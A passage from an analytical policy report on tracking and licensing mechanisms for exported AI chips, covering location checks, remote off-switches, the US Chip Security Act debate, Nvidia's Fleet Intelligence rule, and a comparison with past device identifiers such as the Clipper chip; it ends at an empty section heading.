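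A more serious limitation is that a chip can respond only when it is installed and connected to a network, so the check cannot detect a chip that disappears from a warehouse or a ship. To help address this, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials could pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner who had sold the chips to China would struggle to meet the deadline.

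### What the check reveals

The exchange reveals to the server which chip replied and how long it took. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that it reveals nothing about the model the chip is running or the data it is processing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more private version, in which the device measures its own location and discloses only that it is in a permitted area.

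Location-checking software may collect much more than a chip's location. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their own servers, also records how heavily each chip is working and how much power it draws, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Owners use those figures for monitoring, and they are not needed to locate the chip. A promise that location checks do not reveal the workload is therefore true of the location signal, but owners would also need to know what else the software sends.

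A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will pass every location check.

### Operating licences

An operating licence is a signed permit that a chip needs in order to run. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 proposal by Gabriel Kulp and others at the research organisation RAND, divide the system into three parts. The licence sets how much work the chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

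The meter could count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's operations. A chip that ticks 1.5 billion times a second completes about 130 trillion cycles a day, so a licence for 30 days of continuous work would allow about 3,900 trillion. The chip counts the cycles itself and does not need a constant internet connection.

Before accepting a licence, the chip checks that the issuer signed it, that it names this chip, and that nobody has used it before. The chip needs only the issuer's public key to check the signature. The issuer keeps the private key used to sign licences, so it can decide whether the chip keeps working.

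*Secure, Governable Chips* proposes a system in which the manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licences. The issuer could refuse to renew a licence if it learned that someone had smuggled the chip or that the user had refused a legally required check. The owner could not override that decision, which makes this the strongest form of third-party control.

If the issuer failed to renew a licence by mistake, the chip would stop or slow down when its allowance ran out, just as it would after a deliberate refusal, and stay that way until the issuer sent a new licence. Owners could see the end of the allowance approaching, so a longer licence would give them more time to get a mistake corrected, but it would also give a smuggler longer to use a stolen chip.

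Companies already use licences of this kind to sell extra features. With Intel On Demand, customers pay to unlock functions built into a processor, much as they did with Intel's $50 code in 2010. But the processor still works if a customer doesn't buy a licence. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the technology secure enough for export controls, although a simpler version could arrive sooner as a firmware update.

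A lock could also restrict a chip without disabling it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* describes a limit on the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed. A buyer could still use the chips for smaller jobs, but could not combine enough of them to train the most advanced models.

### An off-switch that needs continuing consent

An operating licence that relies on a single security component has an obvious weakness, since anyone who defeats that component can use the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to build thousands of small security circuits into each chip instead. Every circuit would control some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and would need its own permission:

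1. When the chip is switched on, the circuit's allowance is zero.
2. The circuit produces a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and the circuit stops working when none are left.

Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Ten thousand circuits would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

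The authoriser would disable a chip by withholding permission rather than by sending a command, so this is not strictly a kill switch. Petrie chose this method because a command might never reach a stolen chip that its new owner keeps offline.

The authoriser could be a national regulator or a group of countries. To reduce the danger of a stolen key, Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence. The chip would stop if too many of them refused. Clipper's designers also divided a key between two agents, but a refusal by either agent protected the user, because the police could not then decrypt the call.

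For example, if three of five countries had to sign a licence, any three could shut the chips down by refusing. If all five had to sign, any one of them could do it. Requiring more signatures makes licences harder to forge with stolen keys but makes a hostile shutdown easier, so the number a country preferred would depend on which risk worried it more.

Petrie recommends that licences last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. In an emergency they could use a satellite link or carry the data on a storage device. But the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after a power cut even a chip with several days left would need new permission to work. The authoriser would have to be available at all times, including during disasters that cut both power and communications.

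### Sealed devices

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put a secure processor beside the AI chip and seal both in a protective enclosure. Its makers could programme the processor to enforce different rules as policies changed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version for checking location. The key that proves the device's identity would stay inside the enclosure, and an attempt to extract it could make the chip destroy itself. The paper estimates that development would take one to two years, and that mass-producing the device and adding it to existing chips would take another year.

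With a FlexHEG, a false alarm could be worse than a lapsed permit, because the chip might destroy itself in response and staff could not repair it. If the chip only paused, they could restart it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a large group of chips. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years on average, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day.

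| Mechanism | Who holds the key | What an error could do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip holds its private key; the maker certifies it | A service may refuse to trust the chip, which still runs | In commercial use |
| Location check by delay | The chip holds its private key; the maker or another body runs the servers | The owner may face an investigation, but the chip still runs | Tried on H100s; Nvidia offers location monitoring that cannot disable chips |
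| Operating licence | The maker or a regulator holds the signing key | The chip stops or slows down until it gets a new licence | Sold for extra features; proposed for export control |
| Petrie's off-switch | One or more authorisers hold the signing keys | The chip stops until it gets a new licence | Proposed |
| FlexHEG | The sealed device holds its identity key | A false alarm could disable or destroy the chip | Proposed |

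### Stolen keys and tampering

Someone who copied a chip's private key could move the chip and leave another device behind to respond in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) says Nvidia's current protection is not meant to withstand advanced attacks by people who have the hardware. It proposes identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key.

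Tee and Happel's program makes different parts of a chip race to update a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. The server sends a different starting number each time so that nobody can reuse an old result. Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, running it ten times on each chip with each of two starting numbers. They used eight runs as a reference and tried to match the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better match from two runs was right every time.

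This result is promising, but a real system would have to distinguish millions of chips rather than 24, and keep recognising them as they aged or changed temperature. It would also need very consistent timing. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a 1 per cent variation would be 29 milliseconds, enough to add 2,900 km to the possible distance. Tee and Happel identify timing as a problem, and they tested how well the program recognised chips, not how well it located them.

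The theft of a licence issuer's key would do more damage, because the thief could authorise any number of chips. Requiring several signatures is one defence. Petrie also proposes separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock all of them. But if someone destroyed every copy of a key, the chips that relied on it would never work again. The issuer would therefore need to keep backups in several places and protect each one from theft.

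Owners who want to defeat a lock on a chip have plenty of time to work on it unobserved. Most existing security features protect owners from outsiders, so designers cannot assume that they will also work against the owner. CNAS answers that the protection can depend on the setting. It may be enough for tampering to leave visible marks if officials can visit, but otherwise the chip would have to resist tampering by itself, which is much harder. AI chips also produce a great deal of heat, and a sealed enclosure makes them harder to cool and repair.

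Petrie argues that thousands of separate circuits would put attackers, who usually have the advantage, at a disadvantage, because they would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. The reasoning is plausible, but the design exists only on paper, and nobody can know how well it would work until specialists have attacked a real chip. A flaw in the circuits could also stop legitimate users from using their chips.

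### A new point of failure

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that any tracking system would create a new security weakness and could expose the location of sensitive facilities. He also thinks that honest companies would bear the cost while smugglers found ways round it. Part of his argument is about location beacons and GPS, which a delay check does not need. Avellar and Grunewald reply that a check can be useful even if smugglers can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

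Hoefer's security objection is stronger against licences than against location checks. If the servers that measure delay fail, officials lose information but the chips keep working, whereas a long enough failure at a licence issuer would stop every chip that depends on it. The issuer's power to stop chips would also attract attackers, and O'Gara and colleagues accept that a government could misuse that power. They suggest limiting such controls to the highest-risk chips and defining in advance what officials may do.

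Both systems are awkward for data centres that stay off the internet for security. A location check needs a network connection. Petrie's off-switch could work without one, but staff would have to carry about 10 kilobytes of data, or a few pages of text, out of the building for each request. The owner would want to be sure that the data contained only random numbers.

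## The dispute over tracking and disabling AI chips, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, American lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill intended to help detect whether exported AI chips have ended up in China. In July, the Chinese government demanded that Nvidia explain claims that its chips contained tracking and shutdown functions. Nvidia denied the claims and said it supported only optional software under the user's control. But by December 2026, Nvidia was requiring some foreign customers to use software that reports where their chips are, and Congress was close to passing the bill.

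Tracking a chip and disabling it are separate powers, but the two sides often argued about them together. The bill is mainly about locating chips, while Nvidia's best-known statement on the subject is mainly about kill switches.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers advanced AI chips that are already under export controls, and computers that contain them. The original text would have given the commerce secretary 180 days to require a location check on every such chip before export. The check could use software, firmware, hardware or a physical safeguard.

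On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a softer version by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, a record of the bill's progress. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main clauses and compares them with the original:

| | As introduced, May 2025 | As the committee passed it, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted mechanisms | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | Several options, including site audits and location checks by signal |
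| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year |
| What companies must report | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has suffered tampering | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not gone illegally to a "destination of concern", including signs of tampering |
| Deadline for the reporting rule | 180 days | One year |
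| Study of further controls | Due within one year | Due within two years |
| After the study | The secretary must require any further mechanism judged appropriate, within two years | The secretary may require it, within two years |
| Government record of each chip's location and user | Optional | Optional |

The committee's version allows audits, so it might not require any change to the chips. An exporter could send inspectors to count the chips in a customer's data centre and compare their serial numbers with a list. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the official estimate of the bill's cost, also mentions legal attestations, in which a company formally declares where its chips are. The Commerce Department would choose the required methods, so the bill could lead to built-in tracking on every exported chip or on none.

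Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that the bill's "periodic" audits may not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming could bring missing chips back for the day or borrow others. Random checks would make this much harder. Serial numbers would also expose borrowed chips if inspectors read them from the chips themselves.

The committee's version also sets a narrower goal, since the mechanism must show whether a chip has gone illegally to a country such as China but need not give its exact location. This suits checks based on signal delay, which can sometimes rule out China without finding the building the chip is in.

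The reporting duty, however, became stricter in one respect. If a data centre in Malaysia lost its internet connection and its chips stopped answering location checks, the exporter might have had nothing to report under the original bill, because missed checks alone are hardly credible evidence of smuggling. Under the committee's version, the exporter must report the failure unless someone can verify or repair the mechanism within a reasonable time. A smuggler could no longer avoid a report just by unplugging the chips, but exporters would also have to report some honest owners with unreliable connections.

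The original bill addressed disabling chips only through a study of further controls. It would have required the commerce secretary to examine ways to check what a chip was computing and to change how an illegally acquired chip worked. If the secretary judged such a method appropriate, every newly exported chip would have needed it, so the bill could have led to a kill switch without Congress voting on one.

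The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text proposed that July, appears to drop both subjects from the study. It adds that nothing in the bill directs the secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofence stops a device from working outside a permitted area. The same clause rules out any duty to put location checks in hardware. This wording would reassure chip makers, but it would not forbid the secretary from requiring these features.

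If the bill became law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines, the first requirement could come as late as December 2027, and any stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030. Rehman argues this is much too slow given how fast AI is developing, and wants the public to press the Commerce Department to act sooner.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to cost the government about $12 million up to 2031, mostly for ten extra staff. The figure excludes what exporters would spend on the mechanisms, because the office does not count export licence conditions as a new burden on business.

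### The case for tracking

Supporters of the bill argue that existing controls are too easy to evade because the government loses track of a chip after it leaves the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has very limited resources for following sales through many companies and countries. Transformer describes stopping smuggling this way as almost impossible. If each chip's location could be checked directly, the bureau would have less need to reconstruct the chip's route from invoices and shipping records.

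Asianet Newsable reported that the chip security bill was partly a response to findings by the House's select committee on China that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used advanced Nvidia chips. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the bill became more urgent when a co-founder of Super Micro was charged with smuggling a week before the Foreign Affairs Committee voted.

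The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed to be confident that its chips would not reach the Chinese military. His colleague Bill Huizenga, who introduced the House bill, said it supported the Trump administration's AI plan and had benefited from industry comments, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

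The bill might also benefit chip makers, since its original text suggests that better security could allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to friendly countries. If officials could confirm that chips stayed in Malaysia, for example, they would have less reason to limit sales there. But the bill only calls for recommendations on this from the commerce secretary, so exporters would pay for the mechanisms without any guarantee of looser controls.

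Nvidia disputes the scale of chip smuggling. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount of diversion, tiny compared with the computing capacity China already had. This is weak evidence that smuggling is rare, because supporters of the bill say the authorities cannot find most of it. But supporters cannot measure undetected smuggling either, so the known cases do not show how many smuggled chips a tracking system would detect.

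### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill three weeks before the committee's vote. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) said that SIA members opposed smuggling but could not support requirements for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It warned that rushing to require them could reduce global trust in American chips.

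The industry has practical reasons for concern. A demonstration on a few servers whose operators cooperate cannot show how well a check would work on millions of chips, some held by people trying to defeat it. Chips in offline data centres could not respond to a remote server, and new security software can introduce new flaws. Trade groups wanted government standards experts to study the technology first and Congress to give the existing enforcement agencies more money.

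More money would help, but it would not solve the basic problem of tracking chips after export. The objection about isolated data centres is strong against a bill that requires every chip to answer a signal, but much weaker against the committee's version, which also allows audits. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the SIA, led to the longer deadlines. She offers no direct evidence, but Huizenga's remark about industry comments makes it plausible that those comments influenced the changes.

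The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which has long opposed encryption backdoors, compared the bill to the Clipper chip and argued that location checks would be easy to fool. The comparison is loose, because a basic location check does not give anyone access to the data on a chip. It would be closer if the government later required mechanisms that inspect a chip's computations or stop it from running.

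Foster, the Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the House bill, says Nvidia was more positive in private than its trade association was in public. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had readily agreed in technical discussions that they could meet the bill's requirements, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account or respond to requests for comment. Foster is a physicist who used to design computer chips, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood a technical answer, but he has an interest in presenting the bill as practical.

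Foster's account has some support. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". This is a weaker claim than that the technology is ready or that smugglers could not fool it. Nvidia could therefore have told Foster that it could build a check while its trade association called such checks untested, and both statements could have been true.

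The disagreement about feasibility is partly about what the check has to do. Locating a cooperative customer's chips is fairly easy, but catching a smuggler who controls the building, the network and the server is much harder. Neither Foster's account nor Nvidia's reported statement shows that a check could reliably catch such a smuggler. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that signal checks would be the cheapest of the bill's options. MIT Technology Review judged them the hardest to evade, so even an imperfect signal check may be better than a company's declaration.

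### China summons Nvidia

The proposal affected Nvidia's reputation in China long before Congress voted on it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for sale in China under American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely.

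According to the Taipei Times (2025), Nvidia replied that its products had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's normal security. The regulator published no technical evidence of one. It may also have had a commercial motive, because doubts about American chips help Chinese manufacturers.

On 5 August Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made Nvidia's position more difficult by saying that the government was discussing changes to software or to the chips themselves to better track where the chips are. His comments gave Chinese buyers a reason to worry about Nvidia's next chips, though they did not contradict the company, which was describing the chips it already sold.

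The summons supports the SIA's warning about trust, since a bill that was not yet law gave a foreign regulator grounds to question an American product. However, it is weak evidence about what ordinary customers would accept, because the export controls target Chinese buyers, who therefore have more to fear from American tracking than, say, a German cloud company does.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

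In August 2025 Nvidia said in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips did not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. Some politicians and commentators wanted to build in controls that could disable a chip without the user's knowledge or consent. Nvidia called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

Its main argument was that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers so that one fault cannot bring down the whole system, but anyone who gained control of a kill switch could disable every chip it controlled. The damage could extend beyond AI data centres, because Nvidia's processors are also used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. The argument is persuasive for a switch built into all of these products. It applies less to the Chip Security Act, which covers only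 the most advanced chips and would not itself require a switch.

Nvidia cited Clipper as a warning, writing that the chip had flaws that "could allow malicious parties to tamper with the software" and that the government's access had undermined users' confidence. The claim about confidence fits Clipper's poor sales and the public opposition to it. The claim about flaws is misleading about the best-known one, which let users evade government access but did not expose their calls to outsiders.

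Nvidia also rejected the comparison with phones in the post, arguing that owners choose whether to use features such as Find My and remote erasing, whereas a kill switch in a chip would be permanent and outside the user's control. It compared the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a customer's car. Nvidia said it did support open software for monitoring and maintaining its chips "with the user's knowledge and consent".

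Although its title includes "no spyware", the post never discusses whether a chip should be able to prove its location. Its argument about a single point of failure would not rule out a location check, because the chip would keep running if the check stopped working. Its conditions for software would also allow a location check if the customer agreed to it. Nvidia could therefore develop tracking software while continuing to oppose kill switches.

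### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory for some customers

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that let customers monitor their chips across several data centres. At this stage it was mainly a maintenance tool. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

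Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, summarises a post that Nvidia published in May 2026. By then Nvidia was offering Fleet Intelligence as a managed service, with open-source code so that customers could inspect how it worked. Its main functions were to show customers where all their chips were, monitor the condition of their systems, and use cryptography to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

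On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would verify which chips they had and where, for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia said it would also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

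The tool also records how busy each chip is and how much power it uses, neither of which is needed for such an audit. Customers worried about revealing their business would therefore want to know both what data Nvidia collects and what the Commerce Department receives.

None of the functions Nvidia has described can disable a chip, but Nvidia might refuse to sell more chips to a cloud company whose chips appeared to be in the wrong place.

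The new rule meets some of the conditions Nvidia had set in August 2025 but not others:

| Nvidia's condition in August 2025 | Fleet Intelligence as first offered | For neoclouds outside the US, under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Open, transparent software | Nvidia later released the code | Met |
| The user knows about it | Met | Met |
| The user consents | The customer chooses whether to install it | The customer has to use it under Nvidia's rule |
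| The user controls it | The customer installs it and uses it for monitoring | The customer still uses it for monitoring, but also has to prove to the government where its chips are |

A neocloud that refuses Nvidia's tracking software may have to buy chips from someone else. Nvidia could argue that a neocloud consents by buying the chips, but that is weaker consent than the company described when it praised "optional software features". The Find My comparison, which the company rejected for kill switches, therefore does not fit Nvidia's own tracking rule very well either.

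Some customers may not mind the tool. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems and has a regional office in Malaysia. He told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy chips. He was more worried about new American rules requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. He said the rules could slow sales to honest customers who had already passed background checks, and might end up "vilifying an entire region".

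Rudometkin spoke on the day of the announcement, and his company sells chips rather than running a large AI cloud. His reaction still suggests why buyers might not resist tracking much. If the alternative is no chips, they have a strong reason to accept it. His reaction is weaker evidence of whether they like being tracked.

The rule also covers only one type of customer, and smugglers might turn to other types. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but the largest AI data centres each contain more than that. The rule relies on software running on the customer's own servers, so its value against a dishonest customer depends on how well the cryptographic checks and site visits expose tampering.

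Nvidia's decision weakens the claim that location tracking is impractical, because a company would be unlikely to require software for government audits if it thought the software could not locate its chips at all. But the rule does not show whether tracking would work for every exported chip, which the SIA had questioned.

### The defence bill

Supporters of the Chip Security Act tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for decades, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to pass than one that needs its own vote. A June 2026 amendment to attach the act kept the committee's one-year deadline for the first requirement (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

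By November the Senate's defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. In September Nvidia and its rival AMD had asked the Trump administration to intervene, mainly against the AI Overwatch Act, though they also wanted changes to the Chip Security Act, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The previous year Nvidia had led a successful campaign to remove another chip export measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

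Political conditions then turned against Nvidia. The Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, said he would work to keep the chip measures in the final defence bill. American authorities were investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, over alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed said it complied with export controls and would cooperate. Nvidia also had a leadership crisis when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that sponsors of the bills used the controversy to call for quick action.

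Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence rule three days before Huang was due to answer senators' questions about the company's compliance with export controls. The timing suggests that political pressure influenced the decision. Nvidia may also have wanted to show that it could track chips itself before Congress decided how the company should do so.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the final defence bill. People who spoke to the Bloomberg journalist Maggie Eastland said that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that they had changed little. As she described it, the Chip Security Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, so companies might be able to comply without building anything new into the chips.

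As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. Congress has not released the final text of the defence bill, and both chambers still have to pass it before it goes to the president. By mid-November, the administration had advised lawmakers on the chip measures but had not endorsed them.

### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster already wants to go further than the Chip Security Act. Before he and Huizenga introduced it, he told Reuters that he was planning a bill that would require tracking and stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under the export controls. The Act kept the tracking requirement, but instead of blocking startup it only calls for a study of ways to change how smuggled chips work.

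He now plans to introduce a separate bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae. His party will control the House by then, which may help him get a hearing, but members who support tracking may not support licensing. The version of the Chip Security Act that 42 members voted for in committee allowed exporters to use audits.

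Foster's plan gives some support to the fear that tracking will lead to remote control. A chip that can report its location does not automatically have a way to shut itself down, so the technical step is larger than it may sound. The political step may be smaller, because once officials can see that a chip has been smuggled but cannot do anything to it, some politicians will ask for the power to turn it off.

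## Which explanations fit the cases

Thirteen of the identifiers and control features have outcomes clear enough to compare. Makers or governments withdrew five, kept five without lasting opposition, altered one, and kept two that are still in dispute. None of the five explanations fits all thirteen cases. The conditions that led to protest also differ from those that led to withdrawal.

In the table, disclosure is "told" if buyers could easily learn of the feature before paying, "obscure" if the details were public but few buyers would see them, and "hidden" if outsiders discovered the feature. Control is "shared" if the owner and someone else both had it. Backlash is "strong" if organised opposition had wide support or official backing, "moderate" if many buyers complained or stayed away without organising, and "weak" if there were only small campaigns or scattered criticism. An asterisk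 marks a doubtful entry.

| Feature | Disclosure | Control | Choice | Stated purpose | Buyer alternatives | Backlash | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Told | Third party | None* | State's* | Ready* | Strong | Withdrawn, late 1990s |
| Pentium III serial number | Told | Shared | Opt-in* | Mixed | Costly | Strong | Withdrawn, 2000 |
| Xeon server number | Obscure | Owner | Opt-out* | Owner's | None* | None found | Kept and used, 2024 |
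| IMEI | Obscure | Third party | None | Mixed | None | None found | Kept and used, 2026 |
| Compulsory Sanchar Saathi app | Hidden* | Third party | None* | Mixed | None* | Strong | Withdrawn, 2025 |
| Printer dots | Hidden | Third party | None | State's | Costly* | Weak | Kept and used, 2026 |
| Activation Lock | Told | Shared | Opt-in | Owner's | None* | Weak | Kept and used, 2026 |
| BitLocker recovery keys | Obscure* | Shared | Opt-out | Owner's | Ready | None found | Kept and used, 2026 |
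| HP cartridge lock | Hidden* | Third party | None* | Mixed* | Costly* | Strong | Kept though contested, 2026 |
| Keurig pod lock | Told* | Third party | None | Owner's* | Ready | Moderate | Kept but altered, 2015* |
| Deere repair software | Obscure* | Third party | None | Mixed* | Costly* | Strong | Kept though contested, 2026 |
| Intel's paid unlock | Told | Third party | None* | Mixed* | Ready | Weak | Withdrawn, 2011 |
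| Nvidia's mining limit | Told | Third party | None | Mixed | Costly | Weak | Withdrawn, 2022 |

Several of the doubtful entries concern choice. Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, but the entry is "none" because a buyer could not use its encryption without escrow. "Opt-in" describes what Intel promised for the Pentium III, but for many owners the serial number was on until they installed Intel's utility. Whether an owner can refuse the Xeon number depends on the server. An Indian minister disputed the claim that people could not delete Sanchar Saathi. Some HP owners can decline updates that contain the lock. Buyers could ignore Intel's paid unlock, but they could not use the disabled parts of the processor without paying.

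The alternatives column counts only other products, so Activation Lock and the Xeon number are marked "none" even though many owners can turn them off. For printers, tractors and encryption, the right entry depends on what the buyer needs. Some disclosure entries could also be marked differently. The Sanchar Saathi app was public, but the order to install it was private. HP hid its lock at first but now warns buyers.

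Taking purposes from the original announcements favors the commercial locks. For example, the purpose of Keurig's lock is listed as "owner's", although critics thought its scanner protected pod sales.

### Secrecy

Two cases count against the explanation that features last only while people don't know about them. The printer dots did not run into trouble even after journalists and campaigners exposed them several times. Apple announced Activation Lock openly, and most owners have it on.

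Disclosure still seems to matter. Makers or governments withdrew four of the six features in the "told" group but none of the four in the "obscure" group. One possible reason is that people can more easily organise against a feature that is launched publicly. Low adoption, rather than disclosure itself, may also explain some withdrawals, because companies advertise features that they need people to adopt and have little reason to keep those that few people adopt. The count also exaggerates the advantage of obscurity, since three of the four obscure features were included because they had survived quietly.

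### Control and choice

A third party alone controlled nine of the features, and two of these, the IMEI and the printer dots, lasted without serious dispute. Where the owner had at least some control, three out of four lasted without serious dispute. The IMEI is a counterexample to the claim that owners always reject third-party control, but the weaker claim that such control makes trouble more likely fits the table fairly well.

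Choice and control divide the thirteen features in the same way, since the nine that owners could not refuse are also the nine that only a third party controlled. The overlap is partly a matter of definition, because an owner who can turn a feature off has some control over it. None of the thirteen is a feature that only a third party operates but that owners can decline without losing anything else, so we cannot use these cases to separate the two explanations.

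Critics opposed both Clipper and the Pentium III serial number, though each was formally optional, because they worried about the choice people would have later. They expected government purchasing and export rules to make Clipper the norm, and websites to turn away anyone who withheld a serial number. Declining Activation Lock, by contrast, has no such consequences. Owners will probably accept an optional feature more readily if they can see that refusing it will remain practical.

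### Stated purpose

If owners kept judging features by their purpose, they should have objected when that purpose widened. Governments came to use the IMEI to collect import duty, and police used printer dots to investigate forged train tickets. Investigators have also obtained BitLocker keys that owners stored to avoid losing their data. None of these uses led to withdrawal.

Purpose may matter mainly at launch, when people are paying attention. Later uses also tend to affect a minority, such as travellers who bring a phone into Pakistan, and most owners never notice them. But even at launch, the two features with the most openly governmental purpose, Clipper and the printer dots, had opposite outcomes.

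Features announced mainly for the owner's benefit did best. Three of the four were kept and used, and Keurig's was the exception. If Keurig's feature were classified by the purpose critics saw in it, it would leave this group, and all three remaining features would be successes. However, people may call a purpose selfish because they already dislike the feature, so a classification based on critics' beliefs would partly depend on the outcome it is meant to explain.

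### Buyer alternatives

HP has kept its lock for ten years even though its customers could buy other printers. Competing products put little pressure on a manufacturer if its existing customers cannot easily switch to them.

Across the table, features were somewhat more likely to change when buyers had better alternatives:

| Alternatives when choosing | Features | Withdrawn or altered |
|---|---|---|
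| Ready | 4 | 3 |
| Costly | 5 | 2 |
| None | 4 | 1 |

BitLocker is the exception in the "ready" group. Hardly anyone objected to its recovery keys, and the option to leave matters only when people dislike a feature. Sanchar Saathi is the exception in the "none" group. Phone makers could resist it, even though buyers had no alternative.

### What the pairs rule out

The four closest pairs rule out some explanations more clearly than the whole table does, because entries that two features share cannot explain their different outcomes:

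| Pair | Same entries | Different entries | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III number and Xeon number | None | All five | Withdrawn; kept and used |
| IMEI and compulsory Sanchar Saathi app | Control, choice, purpose, alternatives | Disclosure | Kept and used; withdrawn |
| Keurig and HP | Control, choice | Disclosure, purpose, alternatives | Kept but altered; kept though contested |
| Clipper and BitLocker recovery keys | Alternatives | Disclosure, control, choice, purpose | Withdrawn; kept and used |

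Intel's two numbers differ on everything, so they rule out none of the explanations.

The IMEI and Sanchar Saathi are the most closely matched pair, but the table omits their most obvious difference, which is that only the app would have put government software on the owner's phone. Apple would have had reasons to refuse even if the ministry had published its order. On a strict reading, the pair rules out all five explanations except secrecy, but this difference suggests adding a sixth, which is how much of the owner's private life the feature could reach.

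Control and choice cannot explain why the Keurig and HP cases ended differently, because both companies imposed a lock that owners could not turn off. Their purposes also hardly differed, since critics said that both were protecting sales of refills. The remaining explanations are disclosure and alternatives, which are linked because buyers can use an alternative only if they learn of the lock in time.

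Police access alone doesn't explain why Clipper and BitLocker fared differently, since both kinds of spare key could be obtained with a court order. BitLocker's key is also useful to the computer's owner, who can choose where to keep it.

A feature can also be withdrawn when only the owner holds the keys. Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users after a demand from the government rather than from customers.

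### Explanations outside the original five

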